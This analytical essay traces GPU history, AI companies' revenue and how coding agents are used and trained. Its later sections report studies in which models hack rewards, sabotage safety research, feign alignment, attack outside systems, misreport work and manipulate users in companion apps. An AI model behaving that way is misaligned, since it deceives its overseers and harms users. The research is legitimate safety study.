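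The main operation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications for every example, and the outputs can be calculated separately, much like pixels. CPUs were slow at this, partly because all the data had to pass through a narrow channel between the processor and its memory. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but without a consumer market they had too few buyers to pay for improved versions, whereas gamers were already paying for better GPUs.

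Hooker compares two experiments that trained a network to recognise cats. Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012, and a Stanford-led group did the same task with a few GPUs a year later. Hooker counts four GPUs, but the group's account describes three machines with four each. GPUs made the work much cheaper, but a rich company could do it without them.

Neural networks would therefore probably have succeeded without video games, only later. Their supporters had called for massively parallel computers in the early 1980s, so the idea did not come from the hardware. Neural networks also needed more data. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and no public collection of that size and variety existed until the ImageNet project began releasing one in 2009. Nobody knows how long the delay would have been, and Hooker herself notes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have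 succeeded on different hardware.

Hardware may have had more influence on which kind of neural network became standard. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another and so left much of a GPU idle. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, can process all the words of a training text at once. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, stressed this advantage. The Transformer also translated better than earlier systems, so both its quality and its fit with GPUs favoured it.

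Hooker gives capsule networks as an example of a design that GPUs may have held back. They were meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles better than ordinary image networks, but they relied on unusual operations that ran reasonably well on CPUs and very slowly on GPUs. They have since attracted little interest, perhaps because of the hardware, or because nobody showed that they worked better on large collections of photographs.

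Sometimes researchers can make an idea work by changing it to suit the chip. Removing 90% of a network's connections should cut the arithmetic tenfold, but a GPU gains little if the remaining connections are scattered at random, because it works on data in regular blocks. In 2020 Nvidia introduced chips that could skip two of every four numbers, so removing connections gave a speedup, but only in networks that followed this pattern.

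*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised chips could commit the field to Transformers at the expense of text diffusion, a method that drafts a whole passage, then refines it in several rounds. The example is doubtful because text diffusion, like Transformers, consists largely of matrix multiplication. In 2025 the company Inception already offered a text-diffusion model that ran very fast on Nvidia's chips.

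Researchers also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can develop methods for chips that are not yet widely available, and so help to create a market for those chips. Chip makers are more likely to respond when that market is large.

### How machine learning changed the chip

Scientists were the first new users for whom makers changed graphics chips. According to Dally and colleagues, these changes included simpler programming, double precision and better protection against errors. Nvidia introduced double precision in 2008, a few years after researchers had thought it unlikely. The programmer Fabien Sanglard writes that Nvidia's Fermi chips of 2010 combined two arithmetic units for each double-precision calculation and followed a newer rounding standard. Nvidia also added error-correcting memory to the professional versions.

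Machine learning needed more memory too, but it could use even less precision than games. Training a neural network involves many small, noisy adjustments, so slight rounding errors usually do little harm. Shorter numbers also save memory, so a model with 70 billion weights (the learned connection strengths) takes up 280 GB in single precision but about 35 GB at four bits per weight. Four bits can represent at most 16 values, so chips that use them also store a scaling factor for each small block of numbers.

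In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units called tensor cores to its data-centre chips. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications, and each tensor core could do all of them in one step. The inputs were 16-bit numbers, but the core could add up the results in 32 bits. This helped because adding 1 to 2,048 in the 16-bit format gives 2,048, so a long running total would soon have stopped growing. Chip makers also added faster memory and faster links between chips for AI, as SIGGRAPH's *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (2025) describes.

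Nvidia's accounts show how completely its customer base changed. The early figures in the table come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*, and the later ones come from Nvidia (2026) and the company's results for the quarter to October 2026.

| Period | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year to January 2016 | $2.8 billion (56%) | $0.3 billion (7%) | $5.0 billion |
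| Quarter to January 2026 | $3.7 billion (5%) | $62.3 billion (91%) | $68.1 billion |
| Quarter to October 2026 | Not reported separately | $107.6 billion (93%) | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia stopped publishing a separate gaming figure in the quarter to April 2026. It now combines gaming with workstations, cars and other products under "Edge Computing", as Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) explains. Everything outside data centres brought in about $8.2 billion in the latest quarter, so gaming must have brought in less. Nvidia said the new categories better reflected its sources of growth, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs as a standalone section of its business*.

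Nvidia's annual gaming revenue rose from $2.8 billion in the year to January 2016 to $16.0 billion in the year to January 2026. Its data-centre revenue grew about 570-fold over the same period, to $193.7 billion. On Levinthal's account of speciation, a new market that large should be able to pay for a redesign.

Games cards now include features that began in data-centre chips, such as tensor cores. Nvidia added these to games cards in 2018, when games had almost no use for them, and introduced a feature called DLSS that used them. The GPU draws a smaller image, with only a quarter of the pixels in one common mode, and a neural network enlarges it. Players get more frames per second, though some complain of blurring and other faults.

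They also compete with AI companies for memory and manufacturing capacity. PCGamesN found Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, selling for over $4,000 in 2026, while its flagship card in October 2006 cost $378, or roughly $600 in today's money. Wccftech reports that high memory and system prices reduced demand for consumer PCs in early 2026.

Scientists have also lost performance. Nvidia's 2025 Blackwell Ultra chips did double-precision arithmetic at only a few per cent of the speed of their Blackwell predecessors, though they were about 50% faster at four-bit arithmetic. But memory has grown for every group of customers. Nvidia's current Rubin data-centre chips have 288 GB each, 96 times as much as each of AlexNet's cards.

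### How firmly CUDA holds

CUDA has lasted through these changes. Programmers have written software for it for almost twenty years, and each new Nvidia chip can run most of the old programs. A company that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite code, test it again and retrain staff, much as an office would have had to retrain its typists.

Google has shown that a large company can do without CUDA. In 2015 it began using its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which were not based on graphics chips. The first version had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers and could run neural networks but not train them. Later versions do both, and Google trains its Gemini models on them. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs. The same month, OpenAI made a deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, to deploy enough AMD chips to draw six gigawatts of power.

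These companies can afford to leave Nvidia because most of the cost of switching is fixed, while the saving grows with the number of chips they buy. Suppose adapting a company's software to chips that cost 20% less takes $25 million of engineers' time. A company that would otherwise spend $5 billion on Nvidia's chips saves $1 billion on the chips. A university group with a $100,000 chip budget saves only $20,000, which would pay for very little rewriting.

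Smaller groups get some help from shared software. Most researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a free library that handles the details of the chip. AMD's version of PyTorch still uses the name "cuda" for the GPU, so many existing programs run on AMD chips without changes. AMD also gave many functions in its programming system nearly the same names as their Nvidia equivalents, much as rival typewriter makers adopted QWERTY. Code tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips is harder to move.

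Even customers with alternatives keep buying from Nvidia. Google Cloud runs Nvidia's newest systems (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), probably because many of its customers have software that needs them. Anthropic is also expanding on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2026 show that it paid Groq $13 billion after the two companies signed a licensing agreement. Groq's chips for running AI models have a very different design from Nvidia's. Competing designs evidently have some value, but Nvidia can afford to buy access to them.

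Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 56% in the year to January 2016 to about 75% in the latest quarter. This suggests that many buyers lack a good substitute, though a general shortage of AI chips would also raise margins. CUDA's hold is probably strong on small users and weaker on the few companies that buy the most chips.

### Applying the three tests

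Low precision and small, unprotected memory pass the origin test fairly well, because makers had little reason to charge gamers for features that games didn't need. They also pass the divergence test for scientists. Machine learning needed more memory but not more precision. Neither default passes the persistence test, because makers changed them once other customers could pay.

CUDA passes the persistence test but fails the origin test. Nvidia created it for programmers who wanted to use GPUs for work other than graphics. Gamers helped CUDA spread by buying millions of cards that could run it, but they hadn't asked for it and most never used it directly.

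The GPU's basic arrangement, with many arithmetic units doing the same work side by side, passes the origin and persistence tests. Google's decision to build TPUs around large-scale parallel arithmetic suggests that the arrangement suits neural networks well, which counts against it on the divergence test. But Google designed TPUs after neural networks had succeeded on GPUs. Researchers whose methods ran badly on GPUs had a strong reason to change or abandon those methods, so the needs of today's users partly reflect the chips that were available. This makes the divergence test harder to apply, because some people who would have needed a different chip may never have become customers.

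## Who pays for AI agents first, and what they want from them

AI developers can keep buying chips only if customers pay for the models that run on them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a good deal about its customers when it filed to list its shares in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and that none of it came from advertising.

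### Where the money comes from

Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended November filing. Subscriptions brought in 21% and metered use 79%, with use measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. About 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. They supplied 74% of that year's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers averaged about $230.

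Anthropic divides revenue in its accounts by how customers pay, not by what they use Claude for, so outsiders have to estimate programming's share. Anthropic (2026) announced that annualized revenue from Claude Code, its coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, more than double the rate at the start of the year. The earlier rate was therefore below $1.25 billion, or less than 14% of the company's total of about $9 billion at the time. Companies that make other coding tools, such as Cursor, also buy Claude by the token, so programming as a whole accounted for a larger share than Claude Code alone.

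Spending per user also points to programming. In the third quarter of 2026, users of Claude's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, 2026). This compares the heaviest Claude Code users with the average non-user, so the gap for a typical programmer must be smaller. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, credit Claude Code with putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in making money from models.

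Security came next, at least for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the company's growth to coding and then to Mythos, a model that found more than 10,000 previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Law firms, finance departments and other offices also buy agents, but Anthropic does not report revenue from these customers separately.

The markets for AI customer service agents and companions looked much smaller in 2025. Sierra, a leading seller of customer service agents, reached $100 million in annualized revenue that November. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that companion apps, in which people talk to an artificial friend or partner, would bring in about $120 million over the year. Both have probably grown since.

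### What most people ask for

People mostly use chatbots for things other than programming. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) used AI models to sort messages by topic and found that only 4.2% were about programming. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, and by June 2025 about 73% of messages had nothing to do with paid work. The study covered personal accounts, so it left out most of what companies do with OpenAI's models.

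Claude attracts more programmers, but its users also ask for many other things. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers ordinary chat and Cowork, the company's agent for office work. About 35% of these conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Roughly a third produced explanations, guidance or other conversational answers, another third documents and other written work, and about a sixth code or technical work. In an earlier count, from February 2026, coding was still the most common use, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

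Use is also broadening. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of use of Claude's chat service in February, down from 24% in November 2025. Questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance became more common, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower-wage tasks*. Anthropic reported a similar pattern across countries in September 2025. Coding tended to make up more of Claude's use where adoption was low, while countries with high adoption used it for a wider range of work.

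Metered billing helps explain why revenue and use differ so much. Among work conversations, those in which users build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. At the same price per token, building an app therefore brings in at least about 15 times as much revenue as an explanation. Free users bring in no direct revenue, and Anthropic records the cost of their computing as a sales and marketing expense.

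### Programmers and the approval button

A programmer can usually check an agent's work by running tests and undo a bad edit by restoring a saved version, so interruptions waste more time than mistakes do. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and the user spends 15 seconds approving each one. Approving all of them takes 25 minutes. If one action is wrong and takes five minutes to undo, the user saves 20 minutes by letting the agent run without approvals. But if the wrong action sends a confidential file to a stranger, the user cannot undo it, and spending 25 minutes on approvals would have been worthwhile.

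According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code at first asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Many users turned this off as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined millions of interactions with the company's agents. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 or more did so in over 40%, according to the notes on the study in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*.

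Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people around their tenth session. They seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to intervening when something looked wrong. Part of the rise in automatic approval may have happened only because people found the setting. Users who disliked the tool would also have left long before their 750th session.

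The median turn, from a user's instruction to the end of the agent's work on it, lasted 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Programmers did not want an agent that never asked questions, either. At least on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* describes this result as surprising.

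Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

The difference fits what Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found in about 400,000 sessions. A model read each session and judged who had made the important decisions. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but 20% of those on how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average. Programmers seem to reward an agent that settles the plan with them and then carries it out.

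Frequent requests for approval may also protect users less than they appear to. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command per session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions were safe.

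In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. That October, it announced the same default for most of its other apps. Many people who use those apps have never written a program.

Some of these users may be less able to notice when an agent goes wrong. In the coding sessions, a model also rated how well each person understood the task. Novices achieved success that was confirmed within the session, for example by passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. The ratings came from the same transcripts as the outcomes, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Still, expertise in the task mattered more than being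 a programmer. An accountant who knows how the books should balance can check a script's results without being able to read the script.

### What other buyers reward

Other markets would favour different defaults. The evidence for these defaults is weaker, and some of the entries below are inferences from how the seller makes money.

| Market | What the seller gains from | Default this favours | Basis |
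|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Long tasks with little supervision | Agree on a plan, then work without asking | Usage data |
| Security | Finding weaknesses | Keep trying, and attack when authorised | Product terms and inference |
| Customer service | Closing cases cheaply | Keep to the firm's policies and be brief | Product terms and inference |
| Legal and office work | Reliable finished documents | Show sources, and ask before sending | Inference |
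| Companionship | Subscriptions and time spent | Be warm and keep the conversation going | Measured behaviour |
| Advertising | Influence over purchases | Favour advertisers' products | Inference |

Security teams want an agent that will break into a system when they ask it to, which would be dangerous to offer to everyone. Anthropic therefore sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has different safeguards and goes only to customers in approved programmes for security and life sciences. Similarly, PayPal returned to the gambling market with a separate, restricted service. When a seller can separate its customers this way, one group's unusual needs are less likely to become everyone's default.

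In customer service, the firm pays for the agent but its customers have to talk to it. The software company Intercom has charged $0.99 for each case that its agent, Fin, resolves. It counts a case as resolved if the customer says so or leaves without asking for more help, so someone who gives up in frustration can count as a success. Firms also have reason to stop an agent from improvising. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. But customers who are treated badly may go elsewhere, which limits how much the firm gains from an agent that favours it.

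Legal and office work is harder to check than code. A bad clause in a contract may be discovered only in a dispute years later, and an email is difficult to take back. Buyers will therefore probably want agents that cite their sources and pause before sending anything outside the office.

However, people readily delegate office work when they do it with a coding agent. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single instruction. For 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, Claude Code users left more decisions to the agent. An overall gap remained when both groups used the same model. The users may explain this more than the product does, since someone who writes a blog post in a coding agent is probably comfortable with delegating.

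Companion apps offer the clearest measurements outside coding. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells in six popular apps. In roughly two in five, the app tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased how much people chatted after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, did none of this, so a chatbot can be friendly without behaving this way.

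OpenAI has begun testing ads in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT and has promised that they will not influence its answers. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign pledging to keep Claude ad-free. OpenAI's promise matters more once an agent can shop. If a customer asks for red shoes for up to $100, dozens of pairs may fit the request, and a company that sells ads could profit from which pair its agent chooses without breaking any instruction. This risk is a reason to watch such agents, but it doesn't show that they already behave this way.

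### Is coding a niche?

AI reached a mass market before coding agents existed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code only in February 2025. By August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. The navy had no civilian reactor owners to consult when it chose the light-water reactor, but AI developers could already study how hundreds of millions of people used their models. On this view, programmers are profitable but late customers, so the comparison with early video recorders or submarine reactors fails.

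The objection is persuasive about how models talk. Ordinary users had years to complain about a chatbot's tone, the length of its answers and its refusals before coding agents earned much money. Early chatbot users also didn't share a single unusual need. *Who uses general-purpose AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 344 ChatGPT users in April 2023 that found four types of user, with different priorities on matters such as usefulness, trust and privacy.

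Coding is a first market for agents, though not for the models inside them. Programmers were the first people to pay on a large scale for software that decides, many times an hour, whether to delete a file, spend money or carry on after an error. A chatbot that suggests a recipe never has to make such decisions.

This market is also more of a niche by number of people than by spending. People in computing and mathematical jobs make up about 4% of American workers but were about 30% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users. A large market can still have unusual needs, as gamers did, and its size gives makers more reason to meet them. In Arthur's model, a larger first market is more likely to establish a lasting lead.

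In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) doubts that programmers are a good guide to later demand. Companies may build more software when it gets cheaper, but an insurer that processes claims faster does not get more claims. If so, office work may bring in less revenue per worker than coding, and programmers could remain the most valuable customers long after they become a small minority of users.

Cowork is evidence to the contrary. Anthropic released it in January 2026, 11 months after the preview of Claude Code, and its early adoption was faster than Claude Code's, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). In September Anthropic began merging it with the ordinary Claude chat service. If office workers soon spend heavily too, programmers will have been the dominant buyers of agents for only a year or two, far less time than gamers were for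 graphics chips.

A mass market also makes a poor fit easier to detect. Developers can see where office workers struggle with an agent built for programmers, while an electricity company in 1965 could not see what its choice of reactor would cost. But developers have more reason to fix the problem if those workers pay or might leave for a rival.

Customers also change models quickly. According to Lorica, more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the six months before September. A model behaviour that annoys buyers can therefore disappear within months. But a developer also has to win over its biggest customers again with each new model, so as long as programmers spend the most, it will be under pressure to keep suiting them.

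## How training for one kind of work changes a model's behaviour elsewhere

A developer can keep its models useful to programmers by training them on more programming. It builds practice problems that resemble its customers' work, uses them for reinforcement learning, and then sells the resulting model for every kind of work. An agent that books travel may run on the same weights as one that fixes software, so a habit that earned high scores in coding could also appear when an agent chooses a flight.

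Whether it appears depends on how far the effects of narrow training spread. The best-known experiments on this study bad conduct, such as cheating, which is easier to recognise than an ordinary habit such as asking few questions.

### From customers' requests to scores

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example of customers' requests guiding training. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received but often failed to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the training prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI took no prompts from customers' finished products and at most 200 from any one user. Contractors wrote the prompts for the first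 version, basing some on uses that customers on the waiting list had described.

About 40 contractors also wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. Early customers supplied most of the questions but did not decide what counted as a good answer. After this training, InstructGPT could also follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its training data.

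Some coding products now let customers supply the scores too. The coding-tool company Cursor suggests edits as a programmer types, and in September 2025 it described training its suggestion model on whether people accepted them. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

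0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours making a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

A confidence threshold of 25% suits an edit that a programmer can dismiss with one key, but it would be far too low for sending emails. If a wrong email does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, an agent should send an email only when that email has at least a 95% chance of being right.

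Customers' reactions can also make an agent slower to act. In March 2026 Cursor described a version of its coding agent that had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. It had learned this because the scoring penalised bad edits but not missing ones, so Cursor changed the scoring.

Developers also train agents in artificial environments, each of which combines a practice task, the files and programs the agent may use, and a grader that scores the result. Programming suits this method because software tests can grade thousands of attempts cheaply. Developers buy many environments from specialist suppliers, some of which also build imitation websites and office programs. In September 2025 TechCrunch cited a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

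An agent can learn habits from its training environment that no customer asked for. Suppose an instruction has two possible meanings and the agent guesses the right one 60% of the time. If the environment has no user to answer questions, an agent that stops to ask scores zero, while one that guesses scores 0.6 on average. Enough tasks like this would train the agent to guess. Adding a simulated user who answers questions would remove the incentive, but it would also make the environment more expensive to build and run.

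### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code could change its answers to questions unrelated to code. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset, using 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not warning the user. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the end of humanity. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

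They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither caused the effect, so the flaws in the code can't explain it on their own. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. Secretly giving people dangerous code suggests that the assistant is malicious, while providing it for teaching does not.

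Eight questions give only a rough measure of how far an effect spreads. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. When testing each model, they left out items on the same subject as its training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers.

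The control models showed almost no misalignment, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning in general explains the effect. Models with the same overall rate of bad answers could misbehave in quite different ways. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

The effect also weakens as prompts get further from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similarly a model represented each test prompt and the training data before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. The researchers averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably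 weaker.

The format of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues changed the format of a dataset but kept its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Habits learned from code may therefore spread more to tasks that resemble programming than to ordinary conversation.

### Cheating on coding tasks

No customer wants an assistant that secretly writes insecure code, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary commercial training. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the grader. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what else a model learns when it cheats. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in programming environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable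 to cheating.

The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to do worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct, which nobody had trained it to commit. It cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

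When Anthropic gave the model safety training based on ordinary chat, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to state in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated on almost every task, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Strictly forbidding cheating made that misconduct worse. The likely explanation, similar to the one for insecure code, is that cheating fits a dishonest character unless it is permitted. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude, as a precaution against cheating that it fails to detect. The method doesn't stop the cheating itself, so customers could still get code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

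Other researchers have had mixed results in reproducing the study. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open-weight models in environments with loopholes and compared them with models trained in the same environments with the loopholes closed. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but only some runs led to much wider misconduct.

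One of the worst runs had an average misconduct rate of 12.8% across the tests. Most of that came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague for wrongdoing 65% of the time. On questions like those in the insecure-code study, it gave bad answers only 2.5% of the time.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer replication with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment as runs that never learned to cheat. The UK institute had found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

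Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. A model's stated view of a habit may therefore be a poor guide to how the habit will spread to its other behaviour.

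In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misconduct. They trained two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, in a more varied set of programming environments and did not tell them how to cheat. Both models learned to cheat, and often cheated in new environments too, but they scored about the same as before on Anthropic's misconduct tests. Strictly forbidding cheating did not change this.

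Both models became misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on bad examples, so they were not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that describing the cheats in advance may lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait that goes with a bad character, while a model that discovers many cheats for itself may learn a collection of tricks. They also accept that their training may have been too short or too weak to produce the effect. The choice of model matters too, as EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models carry cheating from one coding problem to another much less readily than GPT-OSS models do.

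Anthropic's later experiment came closer to commercial training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments with known loopholes. They then tested it in simulations based on recent security incidents, where it attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. But in tests with no obvious grader and no reward for misconduct, the trained model appeared aligned.

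In this experiment, cheating spread to other tasks with a score, but not to ordinary conversation. Much of the work people give agents also has a clear measure of success, such as whether a form was submitted or a meeting booked. This work may therefore resemble the coding environments more than chat does, even when the user has never written a program.

### Ordinary habits

A programmer may want an agent that asks few questions, and such an agent is not misbehaving. The experiments on cheating don't measure habits like this, so they are only indirect evidence about whether programmers' preferences are shaping how agents behave for everyone else.

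OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a better example of an ordinary habit spreading. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The scoring for that personality had favoured answers with creatures in them.

The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. But as mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI had rewarded the habit only in the Nerdy setting, but it spread to the others at a much lower level. Some of the model's own answers then became training data, which may have strengthened the habit.

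GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's employees noticed the mentions in Codex, the company's coding agent. A feature of a consumer chatbot had changed the behaviour of a programmer's tool. Models can therefore inherit habits from work other than coding, and even a rarely used product can affect the others if its scoring is strong enough.

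*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports other unintended habits in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach something specific, but a model can also learn accidental patterns within a collection. For example, some models rejected true facts when a question had a particular format. Such a habit depends more on the form of a request than on its subject, so it can appear in work the collection was never meant to cover.

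Good behaviour can also carry over to other kinds of work. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm. On 44 of 53 tests, it did better than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. When the researchers used only health conversations, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including one for cheating in code.

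*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about models reporting success too readily. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

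The researchers then gave each copy tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise or falsifying a report. The documents barely changed the early version's honesty but greatly changed the late version's. Reinforcement learning had apparently made honest reporting depend more on what the model expected a grader to reward. The result comes from unfinished models, so it doesn't show how often the released o3 misreports its work.

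There is less evidence on whether training a model to code makes it ask fewer questions or act sooner in other work. None of these studies compares two otherwise identical models, one with extra coding training, and counts how often each asks before acting in office work. Developers have the models and environments to run that experiment. Ordinary habits have spread from other narrow training, so there is good reason to expect some spread here, but without the experiment there is no good estimate of how much.

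### Can developers keep a habit local?

Paul Christiano, who worked on InstructGPT, thinks that rewarding models in training for high scores instead of for helping people could be catastrophic. He is concerned that models are learning to game the grading. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported.

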